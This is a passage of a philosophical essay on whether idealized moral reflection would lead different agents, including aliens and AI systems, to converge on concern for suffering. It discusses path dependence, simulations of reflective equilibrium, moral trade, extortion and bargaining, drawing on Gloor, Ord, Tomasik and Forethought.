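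Perhaps people should reflect by whatever procedure they already endorse, but a person's attitudes can conflict. Yudkowsky's Fred hates Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should win such a conflict. If it always does, a man who is proud of his cruelty and ashamed of his occasional pity would lose the pity. This approach also makes it impossible to be wrong about how to reflect. A citizen of the second civilisation might prefer a procedure that never shows him evidence of outsiders' pain, and the subjectivist couldn't call that preference a mistake.

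Choosing the idealization procedure that people would endorse if they were idealized is circular, and it rules out very little. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips may later approve of the brainwashing because he believes it showed him what matters. Adding more checks doesn't help much either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking about each step for a thousand years, and he still wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years.

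Carlsmith thinks that torturing cats would really be a mistake for him, because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to do it. This seems right, so an anti-realist can be fairly confident about some results of their own reflection. But it doesn't show that someone raised to think that cats don't matter would come to agree with Carlsmith.

### Choices inside the procedure

Gloor (2022), in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, distinguishes the reflection environment (the options a thinker has) from the reflection strategy (how the thinker uses them). The environment he likes best is a comfortable place, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser. The thinker can question simulations of famous philosophers, enhance a copy of her mind, or find out what she would have believed if she had read the same authors in a different order.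 At the end, she gives the adviser a precise statement of her values. Even with all this help, she has to make many decisions that could affect the values she ends up with.

She has to decide which changes to her own mind to allow. An enhanced copy of her might feel emotions no human has felt and report that they matter more than anything else, and she would have to decide whether she still trusts its judgement. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it become willing to give up all their other values for more. It might feel to them like discovering a moral truth, while everyone else would think something had gone wrong. Hedonists who think that pain reveals its own badness have to explain why feeling agony counts as discovering a moral truth if tasting the sweet does not.

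Her advisers and surroundings matter as well. Even an adviser that tries to be neutral has to choose its words, and complete neutrality may be impossible. If she reflects alone, loneliness may distort her thinking, but if she brings friends, she may drift towards their views. Gloor also points out that the outside world is paused while she reflects, with no factory farms to shut down, so she may lose the sense of urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to preventing suffering. She might come to see herself as a guardian of a future utopia instead. It would be hard to say that one of these states gives the right answer and the other the wrong one.

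Another choice is how much weight to give to intuitions about cases and how much to simple principles. Philosophers call the process of adjusting each to fit the other, until they agree, reaching reflective equilibrium. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated it with artificial agents that try to maximise a score:

Z = a·A + s·S + f·F

A measures how well an agent's theory fits its commitments, S how much the theory implies from how few principles, and F how close the agent stays to its initial commitments. The weights a, s and f add up to one. With a = 0.35, s = 0.55 and f = 0.10, which gives most weight to simple and powerful theories, reflection raised the share of pairs of agents with compatible commitments from 18% to 57%. With a = 0.46, s = 0.10 and f = 0.44, which gives much more weight to initial commitments, the share rose only from 13% to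 23%. So agents may agree much more if they all prize simplicity. Scientists have a reason to prize it if simple theories in physics tend to be true. But Carlsmith asks why anyone should apply the same preference to values if there are no independent truths about value for a simple theory to match.

Finally, the thinker has to decide when to stop reflecting. Gloor calls a strategy conservative if the thinker protects convictions she already has, and open-minded if she tries to learn as much as possible before forming any. Even an open-minded thinker has to become more conservative eventually, or she will never reach a conclusion. If moral realism is true, she should do so when she can see the right answer. Otherwise there may be no such moment, and thinkers who stop at different times could end up with different values.

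### One person in two orders

Suppose that Ines, a doctor, believes that suffering is bad whoever undergoes it but has never decided how it compares with happiness. She uses Gloor's environment to decide whether it would be right to create a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones. She will go through a simulated hour of agony and a simulated month of happiness deeper than any she has known, and she will read two arguments:

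- The separateness argument is that one person's joy can't make up for another person's torment, because the tormented person gets nothing from it.
- The small-steps argument starts from the fact that a good party can be worth a headache. If enough happiness can outweigh a given pain, somewhat more happiness can surely outweigh a slightly worse pain. Repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that enough happiness can outweigh any agony.

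In one run, the agony and the separateness argument come first. Ines becomes convinced that nobody's happiness can justify somebody else's agony. When she later reads the small-steps argument, she thinks one of its steps must be false and finds a plausible candidate, the step at which a pain becomes unbearable. The month of happiness is wonderful, and while it lasts she feels it would be worth any sacrifice, but she attributes this feeling to the happiness and still would not create the future.

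In the other run, the happiness and the small-steps argument come first, and Ines becomes convinced that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. The agony then appals her. She still accepts the principle, but decides that it would take a million happy lives to outweigh one miserable life, far more than she had supposed. During the agony she would have given up anything to make it stop, but she attributes this to the pain. She answers the separateness argument by pointing out that people build roads knowing that some drivers will die for everyone else's convenience. The future contains ten billion happy beings for each miserable one, far more than the million she requires, so she would create it.

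By the end of each run, Ines has had the same experiences, read the same arguments and made her views consistent, but she has used whichever conviction she formed first to judge what came later. Gloor suggests that this could happen if a thinker's attachment to her principles grows each time they fit everything she has considered so far. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, make a related point about Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who begin with the same views and meet the same conflict between a principle and an intuition. One changes the principle and the other ignores the intuition. Both have applied the method correctly, yet their views may never converge again.

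Ines could object that she would run both orders and compare the results. That would be wise, and Gloor's environment allows it. But each version of her could explain where the other went wrong, and she would have no further fact to help her decide which to believe. She might keep only what they agree on, which is that agony is terrible, that it matters whoever feels it, and that nobody should cause it for a small gain. The two versions therefore differ only at the last of the five steps, giving suffering enough weight. If someone started with less concern for outsiders, their two versions might disagree at an earlier step.

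Computer simulations suggest that reflection could often lead different agents to different values. Baumgaertner and Lassiter gave each of ten agents a rule and a set of cases to sort, some of which came with an intuition about the right answer. When a rule and an intuition conflicted, an agent could change the rule, make it stricter or looser, drop the intuition or come back to the case later. Agents that started with different rules ended in nearly ten different equilibria. They reliably ended in only a few when they shared a great deal, including the starting rule, the order of the cases, their way of handling conflicts and their ranking of which features matter most. The simulations probably exaggerate how far idealized reflection would diverge, because the agents never reconsidered a case once they had accepted or rejected it. Their early decisions therefore mattered more than they would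 for a thinker with unlimited time.

Freivogel's agents could revise any of their commitments, and they did better at converging. Of 2,444 pairs in which each agent had exactly one fully coherent end point, 648 pairs, or about 27%, reached the same one. In a typical simulation, about 870 different starting points led to only 22 end points. But among starting points that led to at least one fully coherent end point, 23% led to more than one, because two revisions sometimes scored equally well and the agent picked at random. The simulations are about seven abstract sentences, so they are not direct evidence about suffering. They do suggest that making one's views coherent removes much disagreement but not all of it.

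### Values with no fact to discover

Gloor says that a person has under-defined values if all the facts about her beliefs and psychology still don't pick out one set of values as hers. She might finish reflecting, see all the options clearly and still feel undecided. Or, like Ines, she might become confident each time but reach different conclusions in different runs. Values can also be under-defined to different degrees. Ines's views about agony for a small gain are well defined, while her view about the future with 10³⁵ happy beings is not.

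Gloor compares moral concepts to athletic fitness. Someone who sets out to become as fit as possible will eventually learn that marathon runners and sprinters are fit in different ways, and that no further research will show which is fitter. She can be indifferent between the two, or train for marathons without thinking that sprinters have made a mistake. Similarly, Gloor thinks there are several defensible ways to spell out what it means to do good impartially, and that people who want definite values must at some point commit to one. Carlsmith agrees that people partly create their values. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply refuse to follow him. By the same reasoning, a cruel ruler who learned that he would become compassionate after a million years of thought could refuse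 to follow that compassionate self.

If values are under-defined, it can be reasonable to form some convictions before reflecting further. Gloor thinks someone who understands the options and fears losing a conviction that matters to her has good reason to protect it. One reader replied that he was too confused about questions like the nature of consciousness to form moral convictions safely, and asked why he wouldn't change his mind if he later heard a persuasive argument. Gloor answered that a conviction is only a view that someone is very confident of keeping, so people can still change their minds occasionally. That seems fair, but the reader's worry is serious for anyone who cares about suffering, because a false theory of consciousness could lead them to protect the wrong beings.

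### Whether moral uncertainty undermines realism

Realists can say that Ines's values seem under-defined only because she hasn't found the moral truth yet. In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, also from 2022, Gloor argues that it is hard for someone who is morally uncertain to be confident that such a truth exists, because she has at best an unclear idea of what it is.

One reply is that a few moral truths, such as the wrongness of torturing innocent children, are self-evident and show that there is a moral reality, even if much of it remains unknown. Gloor accepts that nearly everyone finds such claims compelling, but argues that they are no evidence of further truths about disputed matters, such as what makes a life go well or whether it is good to create happy people. If all reflective agents could see that torturing children is wrong, they would have gone some way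 towards judging suffering bad, but they would still not know whether Ines should create the future.

Another reply is that you can know something exists without knowing exactly what it is. If you glimpse a big grey animal behind some bushes, you can be sure it is there without knowing whether it is a hippo or a rhino. Early chemists and mathematicians seem to have been in a similar position. Gloor responds that cave people who counted mammoths had no definite concept of mathematics, because nothing in their thoughts determined whether it included imaginary numbers. Chemistry and mathematics became definite subjects when people agreed on methods for settling questions, and moral philosophers have no such methods.

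This is a good reason not to be confident in realism, but a weak argument that it is false. Chemistry also once lacked agreed methods, and the facts about oxygen were the same then as they are now. Gloor concludes that the case for an informative kind of realism must rest on evidence that careful thinkers would converge under ideal conditions. If he is right, realism cannot be an independent reason to expect convergence, because we would need to expect convergence before we could be confident in realism.

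### Reflection as a partly random walk

Forethought's comparison of moral reflection to an at least partly random walk explains why values that are close together now may not stay close. Whether their starting points would still matter after a very long walk is a separate question, which a simple calculation can help to answer. Suppose that values vary along a line and that two groups start 100 steps apart. At each stage, everyone takes one step in a random direction. After n stages, a typical person is about √n steps from where they began. An observer who sees where someone has ended up, and guesses that they started from the nearer of the two places, will do as follows:

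| Stages of reflection | Typical distance from start | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 steps | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 100 steps | about 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 steps | about 52% |

A purely random walk counts against convergence. It also counts against the case for early influence, because it eventually erases the effect of where anyone started. Path dependence requires people's steps to get smaller over time, as they would if early convictions made later changes of mind less likely.

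A weak but steady pull towards one point would change this result. If everyone also moved 1% closer to that point at each stage, the average distance between the groups would fall from 100 steps to less than one within 500 stages, and a typical person would stay within about seven steps of the point. Whether agents converge therefore depends more on whether something pulls them all in the same direction than on how much of their reflection is random.

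Forethought doubts that anything would lead reflective agents to the same values if anti-realism is true. It imagines two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise happiness minus suffering. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. Forethought compares relying on shared human preferences to produce this agreement to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack. Advanced technology would make agreement harder, because some people might stay human while others enhanced their bodies or became software in any of a million forms, and they might rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities.

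This argument is convincing about the best possible future but much less so about suffering. A small disagreement about which experiences to produce could lose most of the best future's value, but two utilitarians who want to fill the galaxy with different kinds of bliss can still agree that nobody should fill it with agony. Agents may also disagree about which machines can suffer and how much happiness would outweigh their pain, but they don't need precise agreement on these questions to agree that agony matters.

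### From sensitivity to convergence

Ngo suggests asking how much people's values converge or diverge as their concepts improve, instead of asking whether there are moral facts. People once explained disease by curses and now explain it by bacteria. Future discoveries may also replace some of the concepts people use to state their values, and people will then have to restate those values in new terms. At one end of Ngo's spectrum, which he calls anti-realist, tiny differences in people's starting values, or in how they restate them, lead to very different values. At the other end, which he calls realist, even people who start with very different values end up with nearly the same ones.

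In Ngo's examples, reflection can bring agents' values closer together or move them further apart. A reasonable egoist who accepts Parfit's view of personal identity will start to care about people who are partly him, which makes his values more like a utilitarian's. Ngo also imagines two people with almost the same values, who both make great sacrifices to avoid coercing others. Both come to believe that a mind consists of many parts with different aims. One decides that it is also wrong for her conscience to coerce the rest of her through guilt, while the other still objects only to coercing other people.

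Learning more could also make agents' views about suffering either more alike or less alike. If the second civilisation learned that there is no sharp line between its citizens and outsiders, its citizens might find it hard to keep caring only about their own kind. But future science might show that what people now call suffering is several different things, such as an unpleasant feeling and a frustrated goal. Two people who had always agreed that suffering is bad might then disagree about a machine whose goals are constantly frustrated but which feels nothing.

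Ngo's spectrum makes the disagreement between realists and anti-realists easier to test, but it still has free parameters. He relies on there being a reasonable way to restate old values, because otherwise someone could just pretend that the old concepts still made sense, but people may disagree about what is reasonable. Ngo responds by asking whether their standards of reasonableness would also converge, and he admits that the framework offers no further guidance if they don't.

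### What realists would have to show

The best realist reply is that people disagree now because they know little and reason badly, so their disagreement is weak evidence about where idealized reflection would end. Many moral disagreements are really about facts, and others depend on mistakes people would admit if someone pointed them out. Forethought quotes Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our greatest philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do philosophy. A superintelligence might easily resolve most of our disputes.

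This reply is a strong answer to anyone who argues directly from present disagreement to permanent disagreement, but it only removes an objection. To establish that agents would converge, realists would have to show that disagreement keeps shrinking as ignorance and error disappear, and that what remains is small enough. They would also need to identify the errors without assuming the answer. In Ines's case, they might say that her memory of the agony had faded by the time she reached the happiness, and that a better thinker would keep both experiences vivid at once. This correction is plausible because forgetting what something was like is a kind of ignorance whichever view turns out to be right, and it might bring her two runs closer together. But she would still have to give up either a step in the small-steps argument or her conviction that some agony is beyond compensation. Calling one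 of these choices an error because it leads to the wrong view would assume what realists are trying to prove.

Realists also need something that would steadily pull reflecting agents towards the correct view. Forethought suggests two possibilities: the arguments for that view might be much stronger than the arguments for any other, or experiences might reveal their own value, as meta-ethical hedonists think. Either should influence aliens and AI systems as well as humans, although experiences could influence only the minds that have them. If only humans moved towards the same values, their common starting point would explain it just as well, and an anti-realist could accept that explanation.

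## How agents could converge without moral facts

If many species evolved in social groups under similar pressures, they may share a starting point with humans. Anti-realists can accept that reflection might then lead those species to similar values, even though nothing makes those values correct. Anti-realists can also accept that agents who never agree might strike deals that spare others as much suffering as agreement would.

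### The convergent morality thesis

Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the first idea in a 2024 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, during Draft Amnesty Week, an event for publishing unfinished work. His convergent morality thesis holds that the extrapolated volitions of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds roughly coincide with each other and with what we would end up thinking was good. This is a prediction about where minds end up, so it doesn't require moral facts. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is about 75% likely, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, though he doesn't hold the number firmly.

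His evidence comes mostly from people. Reflection seems to lead them to conclusions they can support with arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. When he imagines giving someone control of the universe, he cares more about whether they would work hard to find out what is right than about their present moral views. He feels this more strongly about morality than about taste in art, and more strongly about people from cultures like his own. One reader replied that this shows only that people share some assumptions and ways of arguing, perhaps because they conform to each other. That may not be enough to make their moral views converge.

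Cotton-Barratt considers three possibilities and, if forced to guess, gives them these probabilities:

- 40% that each human's extrapolated volition is significantly different, so that the agreement reflection seems to produce now would eventually fall away.
- 15% that many humans would converge, but on values that depend on human quirks, so that other minds would not join them.
- 45% that humans would converge on something more universal, which some aliens would reach too, perhaps mostly those whose moral intuitions also evolved in a social setting.

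He gives agreement among humans the lowest probability because it needs a more complicated explanation, in which human minds are unusually similar to each other compared with other minds. This seems too harsh. Nearly all humans find the smell of rotting meat disgusting, while vultures don't, simply because humans inherited similar noses and brains. Humans could have similar values for the same reason.

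The 45% is also well below the 75% he gives the whole thesis. Most of the difference presumably comes from what he calls the convoluted case, in which minds with different values reach a grand bargain and all pursue what they agreed on. If so, a good part of his confidence depends on counting a bargain as convergence.

Even if the thesis is true, it is much too weak to support the redundancy claim. If one possible mind in twenty would converge with us, that is not a tiny fraction, but an AI developer might still build one that would not. The thesis also does not settle how much the shared values would include concern for suffering, which depends on where our own reflection would end.

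### What social life could teach any species

Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, because the same laws of optics apply to both. Group living might also have its own laws. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests that extraterrestrials might share our rules that one should tell the truth, keep promises and be just, and that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. Ruse and Wilson, in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, object to treating ethical premises as independent of human evolution, the way mathematical propositions are.

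Both could be partly right if some rules help almost any society and others depend on a species' history. IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* describes the philosopher Erik Wielenberg's view that human moral dispositions come from our long childhood, which requires parents to stay together and other adults to help them. A species whose young could look after themselves from birth might never develop such dispositions. If Wielenberg is right, aliens that raise helpless young together are the most likely to share our morality, while AI systems have no childhood to give them these dispositions.

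Cotton-Barratt separates the two kinds of rule by imagining one society that deeply values paperclips and another that deeply values staples. Both would probably forbid stealing, and both might develop something like utilitarian instincts about sharing out resources, because these would help them make more paperclips or staples. But the paperclip makers would have no reason to start valuing staples. Any successful society can work out the rules of cooperation, but it can't work out its final aims in the same way.

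Agents with other goals seem to have practical reasons to prevent some suffering, but not all of it. Suppose the paperclip makers can feel pain. Citizens who are afraid of assault will spend time guarding themselves when they could be making paperclips, so a law against hurting fellow citizens would increase production. But if a machine works equally well in agony, they have no such reason to relieve it. Forethought points out that oppressed groups have won much of their progress by protesting, striking and building movements, which the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do. Future designers could also create digital minds that never complain.

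The same limit applies to theories that base morality on mutual advantage. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned draft, notes that the contractarianism of Thomas Hobbes and David Gauthier might strongly predict convergence. On such views, moral rules are roughly those that self-interested agents would accept because everyone who follows them benefits. The draft also considers a view like Railton's, on which moral truths are the practices that people non-randomly converge on, but warns that this view may work only while most agents have roughly equal abilities. That condition excludes hens and captive machines, so agents could converge this way without extending their concern to them.

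Much of human morality developed because it helped societies make more humans, but Cotton-Barratt sees that goal as scaffolding that people will eventually give up and in many cases already have. Many people's concern for farm animals fits this view well, since it doesn't help make more humans. It is harder to say whether the staple makers would give up their goal, because staples are what they ultimately want. If they can suffer, though, they probably also want their own pain to stop, whether or not that helps them make staples, and the arguments from consistency could lead them to extend that concern to outsiders. If they feel nothing, they have no such concern to extend. So probably not every society would arrive at universal concern for suffering, but it may be fairly common among evolved animals that reflect.

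### Handing the decision to a shared process

People could also reach the same outcome by giving the decision to the same process. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares reports that AI alignment researchers often say it shouldn't matter who builds the first very powerful AI, if they do the job properly. There should be a "path-independent attractor-well", meaning a good result reachable from many starting points. Soares guesses that following his own extrapolated volition would differ little from following humanity's. He cares about fairness and about people choosing their own future, so his idealised self might let humanity's volition decide.

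If everyone's idealised self handed over the decision in this way, it would hardly matter whose volition an AI followed, even if people still disagreed about much else. But Soares's idealised self would do so because Soares already values fairness, and the idealised self of a ruler who wanted only to be obeyed might not. A critic in the comments added that no such process is neutral, because whoever picks it relies on their own values. A process that extrapolates only human volitions would protect hens only as far as those humans cared about them.

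### Buying a reduction in suffering

Agents who disagree about suffering can still trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses that term for any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer on farms. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as he eats no meat. Each thinks the deal improves the world, and Paul's purchases no longer support the farms, although his view of animals hasn't changed.

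Ord mentions John Rawls's distinction between a *modus vivendi*, a compromise between values in which parties cooperate because it suits them, and an overlapping consensus, in which they cooperate "for the right reasons". An overlapping consensus needs some agreement in values, which convergence would produce.

A small minority could prevent a great deal of suffering by compromise if the majority were merely indifferent to it. Suppose a society has 10,000 units of computing power. The majority owns 9,900 and uses them to run programs that suffer. A painless version of the programs exists, but it does 0.5% less work, so the majority doesn't use it. The minority owns the other 100 units, or 1%, and cares only about preventing suffering. It offers the majority 60 units in exchange for switching every program to the painless version. The majority would then have 9,960 units doing as much work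 as about 9,910 did before. This is more than it gets from its original 9,900, so it accepts, and the minority ends all the suffering while keeping 40 units.

The outcome depends heavily on how much the majority would have to be paid. If the painless programs did 2% less work, the minority could pay to switch only about half of the machines, even if it gave away everything it owned. And if the majority wanted the machines to suffer, perhaps as a punishment, it might refuse any payment.

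In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) describes a deal like this, in which people who want to prevent suffering give up stars and planets, and in return others use slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer. He thinks people who want to prevent suffering are well placed to trade because they aren't trying to fill the universe with anything. Nobody today could enforce a contract covering distant galaxies, but Forethought thinks superintelligence could make contracts fully enforceable. It is harder to know what the other side would have done without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat for his health, and someone else might start eating meat just so that Victoria would pay them to stop.

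#### Weak concern that everyone shares

When nearly everyone cares slightly about suffering, the deal can be much larger. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or spend it on a good everyone values, and each values the first use a thousand times as much as the second. If they act separately, they all choose the simulations. If they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

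This result is attractive to anyone who expects reflection to produce only a faint concern for suffering. But each person would do better still if the other 999,999 switched and they kept their own simulations. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem and thinks governments might have to fund shared goods through taxes. It also describes an unpleasant way to avoid contributing, in which people who expect a deal that only those who care will have to fund could modify themselves so that they no longer care. If many people did this, the prospect of a deal would remove the concern that the deal depends on.

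The example also requires people to share some values but not all of them. Without any shared values they would have no common good to contribute to, and people who agreed on everything would need no deal. The shared good might not reduce suffering either. For example, people could agree to punish wrongdoers excessively.

#### Whether a bargain can become agreement

Cotton-Barratt's convoluted case extends bargaining to minds that never meet. Each mind would work out what distant minds with other values might accept, and do its part expecting them to reason the same way. He admits that he doesn't understand the mechanisms well enough to be confident about this. One reader objected that this isn't convergence, because agents who had converged would have nothing to trade. Cotton-Barratt accepted this for simple trades but suggested that minds might notice what many others were aiming at and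 let that influence their own reflection.

A bargain between two people with different values could lead them to agree. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing what is just, and suggests that someone who gives up meat as part of a deal might gradually become more compassionate. Tomasik observes that people sometimes come to regard a compromise as right in itself. But the person who gave up meat might equally remain indifferent to animals for life.

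A machine that would otherwise be in agony benefits just as much if its owner switched to the painless program for payment rather than out of concern, as long as the deal lasts. But an owner who was only paid will do only what the terms require. If engineers later invent a new kind of machine that can suffer, that owner will check whether the contract covers it, rather than try to find out how it feels, as an owner who cares about suffering would. The paid owner may also go back to the old programs if the minority runs out of things to offer.

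### Threats

An agent that will give up resources to prevent suffering is also open to extortion. Someone with no interest in hurting anyone could threaten to create suffering unless the minority who care about it hand over their resources. Ordinary trades leave both sides better off by their own standards, but Forethought notes that a victim of extortion, whether or not they give in, will probably think the world is worse than if the extorter had never existed.

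Suppose that after the deal in the example, an extorter demands the minority's last 40 units and threatens to run programs designed to suffer a thousand times as much, per unit of computing power, as the original ones. The minority refuses because giving in would encourage other extorters, and the extorter carries out the threat. Using only 10 units, or 0.1% of the society's total, the extorter would cause more suffering than the deal had prevented.

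The thousandfold figure is invented, but deliberate torment could well be far worse than suffering that is only a side effect. Forethought thinks people who can pool resources to fund shared goods would still be better off by their own standards, even though pooling might make them easier to threaten. It makes a possible exception for people who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes, because they face the risk of threats but gain less from the goods that cooperation funds. Convergence would remove much of this danger, because an agent that cared about suffering as much as its victim did would hate to carry out such a threat. A legal system could also help, but Forethought isn't sure that all sides would accept one that reliably prevented threats.

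### Power at the start of bargaining

A side's share of a bargain depends on what it could get without one. Tomasik imagines two sides racing to build an AI that will let the winner decide everything. Animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats, and deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is. Each side scores 100 for complete victory and 0 for defeat, so if they are equally strong, fighting gives each an expected score of 50. They might instead agree to eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects. This deal could be worth about 60 to each side.

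If the welfarists have only a 20% chance of winning, fighting would give them an expected 20 points and the ecologists 80. Tomasik applies a standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. With his assumptions about which deals are possible, the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Compared with fighting, they gain 14 and 8 points, but the welfarists get far less than they would have as equals. Tomasik accepts that in such bargains "might makes right". The animals take no part in the bargaining, so if nobody with power cares about them, nobody will offer anything on their behalf.

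This makes early influence important again, because advocates can no longer rely on everyone eventually coming to care. With trade, though, it may be enough that a minority cares, provided it has something to offer when the important bargains take place. Instilling concern in a few of the people or AI systems likely to control resources could then do a lot of good. But Forethought warns that if power is concentrated in a few hands, a minority view is less likely to be represented at all.

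Tomasik thinks it would be easiest for competing groups to divide up space before the first self-replicating probes leave. Afterwards, one round of talks across our supercluster of galaxies would take about 110 million years. But he also warns against settling too early. The movement to help wild animals is small now, and he expects that it could become much stronger, so it might get a better deal by waiting.

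When deciding what to do, Cotton-Barratt would give little weight to the possibility that each person's extrapolated volition is different. If it is, he says, even the person he will be tomorrow would probably end up wanting something else, so he has less reason to favour his own eventual values over those of other reasonable people. A reader objected that people's extrapolated views would probably still be related to their present views and culture, and that people with similar views could trade or come to control much of the future. If the reader is right, early influence would matter more if people's extrapolated views differed than if they converged, because who cares about suffering now would help determine who represents that concern in later bargaining.

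## How much concern for suffering convergence would have to produce

What an agent will trade away to prevent suffering depends on how much it cares, and agents who all think suffering is bad can care by very different amounts. A man can think his hens' pain is bad and still think that cheap eggs are worth it. So even if reflection led every powerful agent to judge suffering bad, they might go on causing a great deal of it. Concern for suffering comes in degrees, which form a rough ladder:

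1. Suffering is bad. Other things equal, it is better for a pain not to occur.
2. All suffering counts, including that of animals and digital minds.
3. Suffering outweighs many competing goods, such as profit, entertainment and scientific knowledge.
4. Preventing the worst suffering has priority, so even very large gains of other kinds don't justify causing it.

The arguments from consistency could take an agent from the first rung to the second, but they only address whose suffering counts and leave open how much weight it should get. The upper two rungs describe in more detail the last of the five steps, giving suffering enough weight.

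The views that give suffering the most weight vary a good deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) explains that on most suffering-focused views, other things matter too. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), sorts the utilitarian versions by strength. On the most extreme, only suffering matters. On a slightly milder one, happiness matters too, but no amount of it can outweigh even a pinprick. On a threshold view, happiness can outweigh minor pains but not sufficiently terrible suffering. On the weakest version, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more.

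### A billion happy lives and a million miserable ones

Suppose the second civilisation comes to agree with the first that suffering is bad whoever undergoes it, including hens and machines. The two still disagree about whether happiness can make up for suffering. The second accepts any suffering that enough happiness outweighs, while the first thinks no amount of happiness makes up for a life of extreme misery. Engineers now offer both civilisations a project that would create a billion happy lives and a million miserable ones.

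The Refusers turn it down. The Weighers first have to decide how many happy lives it takes to outweigh one miserable life:

| Happy lives needed to outweigh one miserable life | Net value of the project, in happy lives | Most they would give up to prevent all the misery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 million | 1 million happy lives |
| 100 | 900 million | 100 million happy lives |
| 1,000 | 0 | the whole project |
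| 10,000 | −9 billion | the whole project |

At a hundred to one, the Weighers go ahead, and they think the Refusers have given up something worth 900 million happy lives. Greater wealth makes the disagreement worse. With the resources for ten thousand such projects, the Weighers would build them all, leaving ten billion beings in misery, and consider the result ten thousand times as good as a single project.

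The Weighers do care about the misery, though. If a redesign would prevent all of it and still create 950 million happy lives, they would choose the redesign, and so would any Refusers who see some value in happiness. If the redesign allowed only 850 million happy lives, the Weighers would keep the original. So the two civilisations act differently only when avoiding misery means sacrificing much else of value. If future technology makes it possible to avoid misery with little sacrifice, convergence on the third rung might be enough to make early influence redundant. If some of the most useful or enjoyable things a civilisation can build involve a lot of suffering, convergence would have to reach the fourth rung.

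### Rival outlooks that could both last

In *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong from no later than April 2026, Vaniver doubts that further reflection would settle the argument between Weighers and Refusers, though a realist might expect it to. A moral endpoint is a view that can't be improved on by its own standards. Facts rule out many candidates, because people tend to abandon policies that fail. Other candidates are incoherent. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi thought that people were bad by nature and needed rites to improve them. One could also coherently think that people are good by nature and drop the rites, but it is hard to see why naturally good people should let the rites overrule them.

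Agents who know the facts and have coherent values may still reach different conclusions. Vaniver expects at least two to survive. Someone who wants only to minimise suffering could coherently conclude that the universe should contain no life, while someone who thinks life's joys outweigh its sorrows would want a great deal of it. Vaniver presents this as a suspicion, based on doubt that any argument could persuade every possible mind. That doubt is fairly weak support, since a coherent view can still lose to a better argument, and the best arguments on each side are more informative.

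Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives something close to the Refusers' view from two claims that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to the world, the result is worse overall if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

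He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. If one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad ones, then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand, and so on for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the first claim. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second claim, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any given number of happy ones. One tortured life is worse still, so no number of happy lives can make up for it.

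Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. Its most serious problem is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since a long future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. He thinks a defender could make this problem less serious by using the word "tortured" only for lives so dreadful that perhaps nobody will ever live one, or by finding reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which outcome is better.

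Ord reaches the opposite conclusion with a more careful version of the small-steps argument that Ines read. If no pain is infinitely worse than one that is barely distinguishable from it, then a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick. Some amount of happiness outweighs the pinprick, so a large enough amount must outweigh the agony. To avoid this conclusion, the Refusers have to accept a sharp break somewhere between the pinprick and the agony, as Ines did in her first run. Ord finds that very unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting it.

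Both arguments are valid, so each side can keep its view by rejecting one of the other's premises. A Weigher who reads the first can decide that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than torture, and a Refuser who reads the second can accept the sharp break. Neither has to get a fact wrong or contradict themselves. We would expect roughly this if there were two stable endpoints, although a new argument might still move one side.

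Magnus Vinding's change of mind illustrates how consistency can lead to different conclusions. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he recalls that he used to be a classical utilitarian, mostly because he wanted to be consistent. He thought death was bad because it meant less conscious life. Failing to create a happy person also means less conscious life, so he concluded that an empty universe would be a tragedy. He later decided that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated wishes it involves, and someone who never exists has neither. This position is as consistent as his earlier one. His case also shows that people can leave a view that looks final, at least while their reflection is far from ideal.

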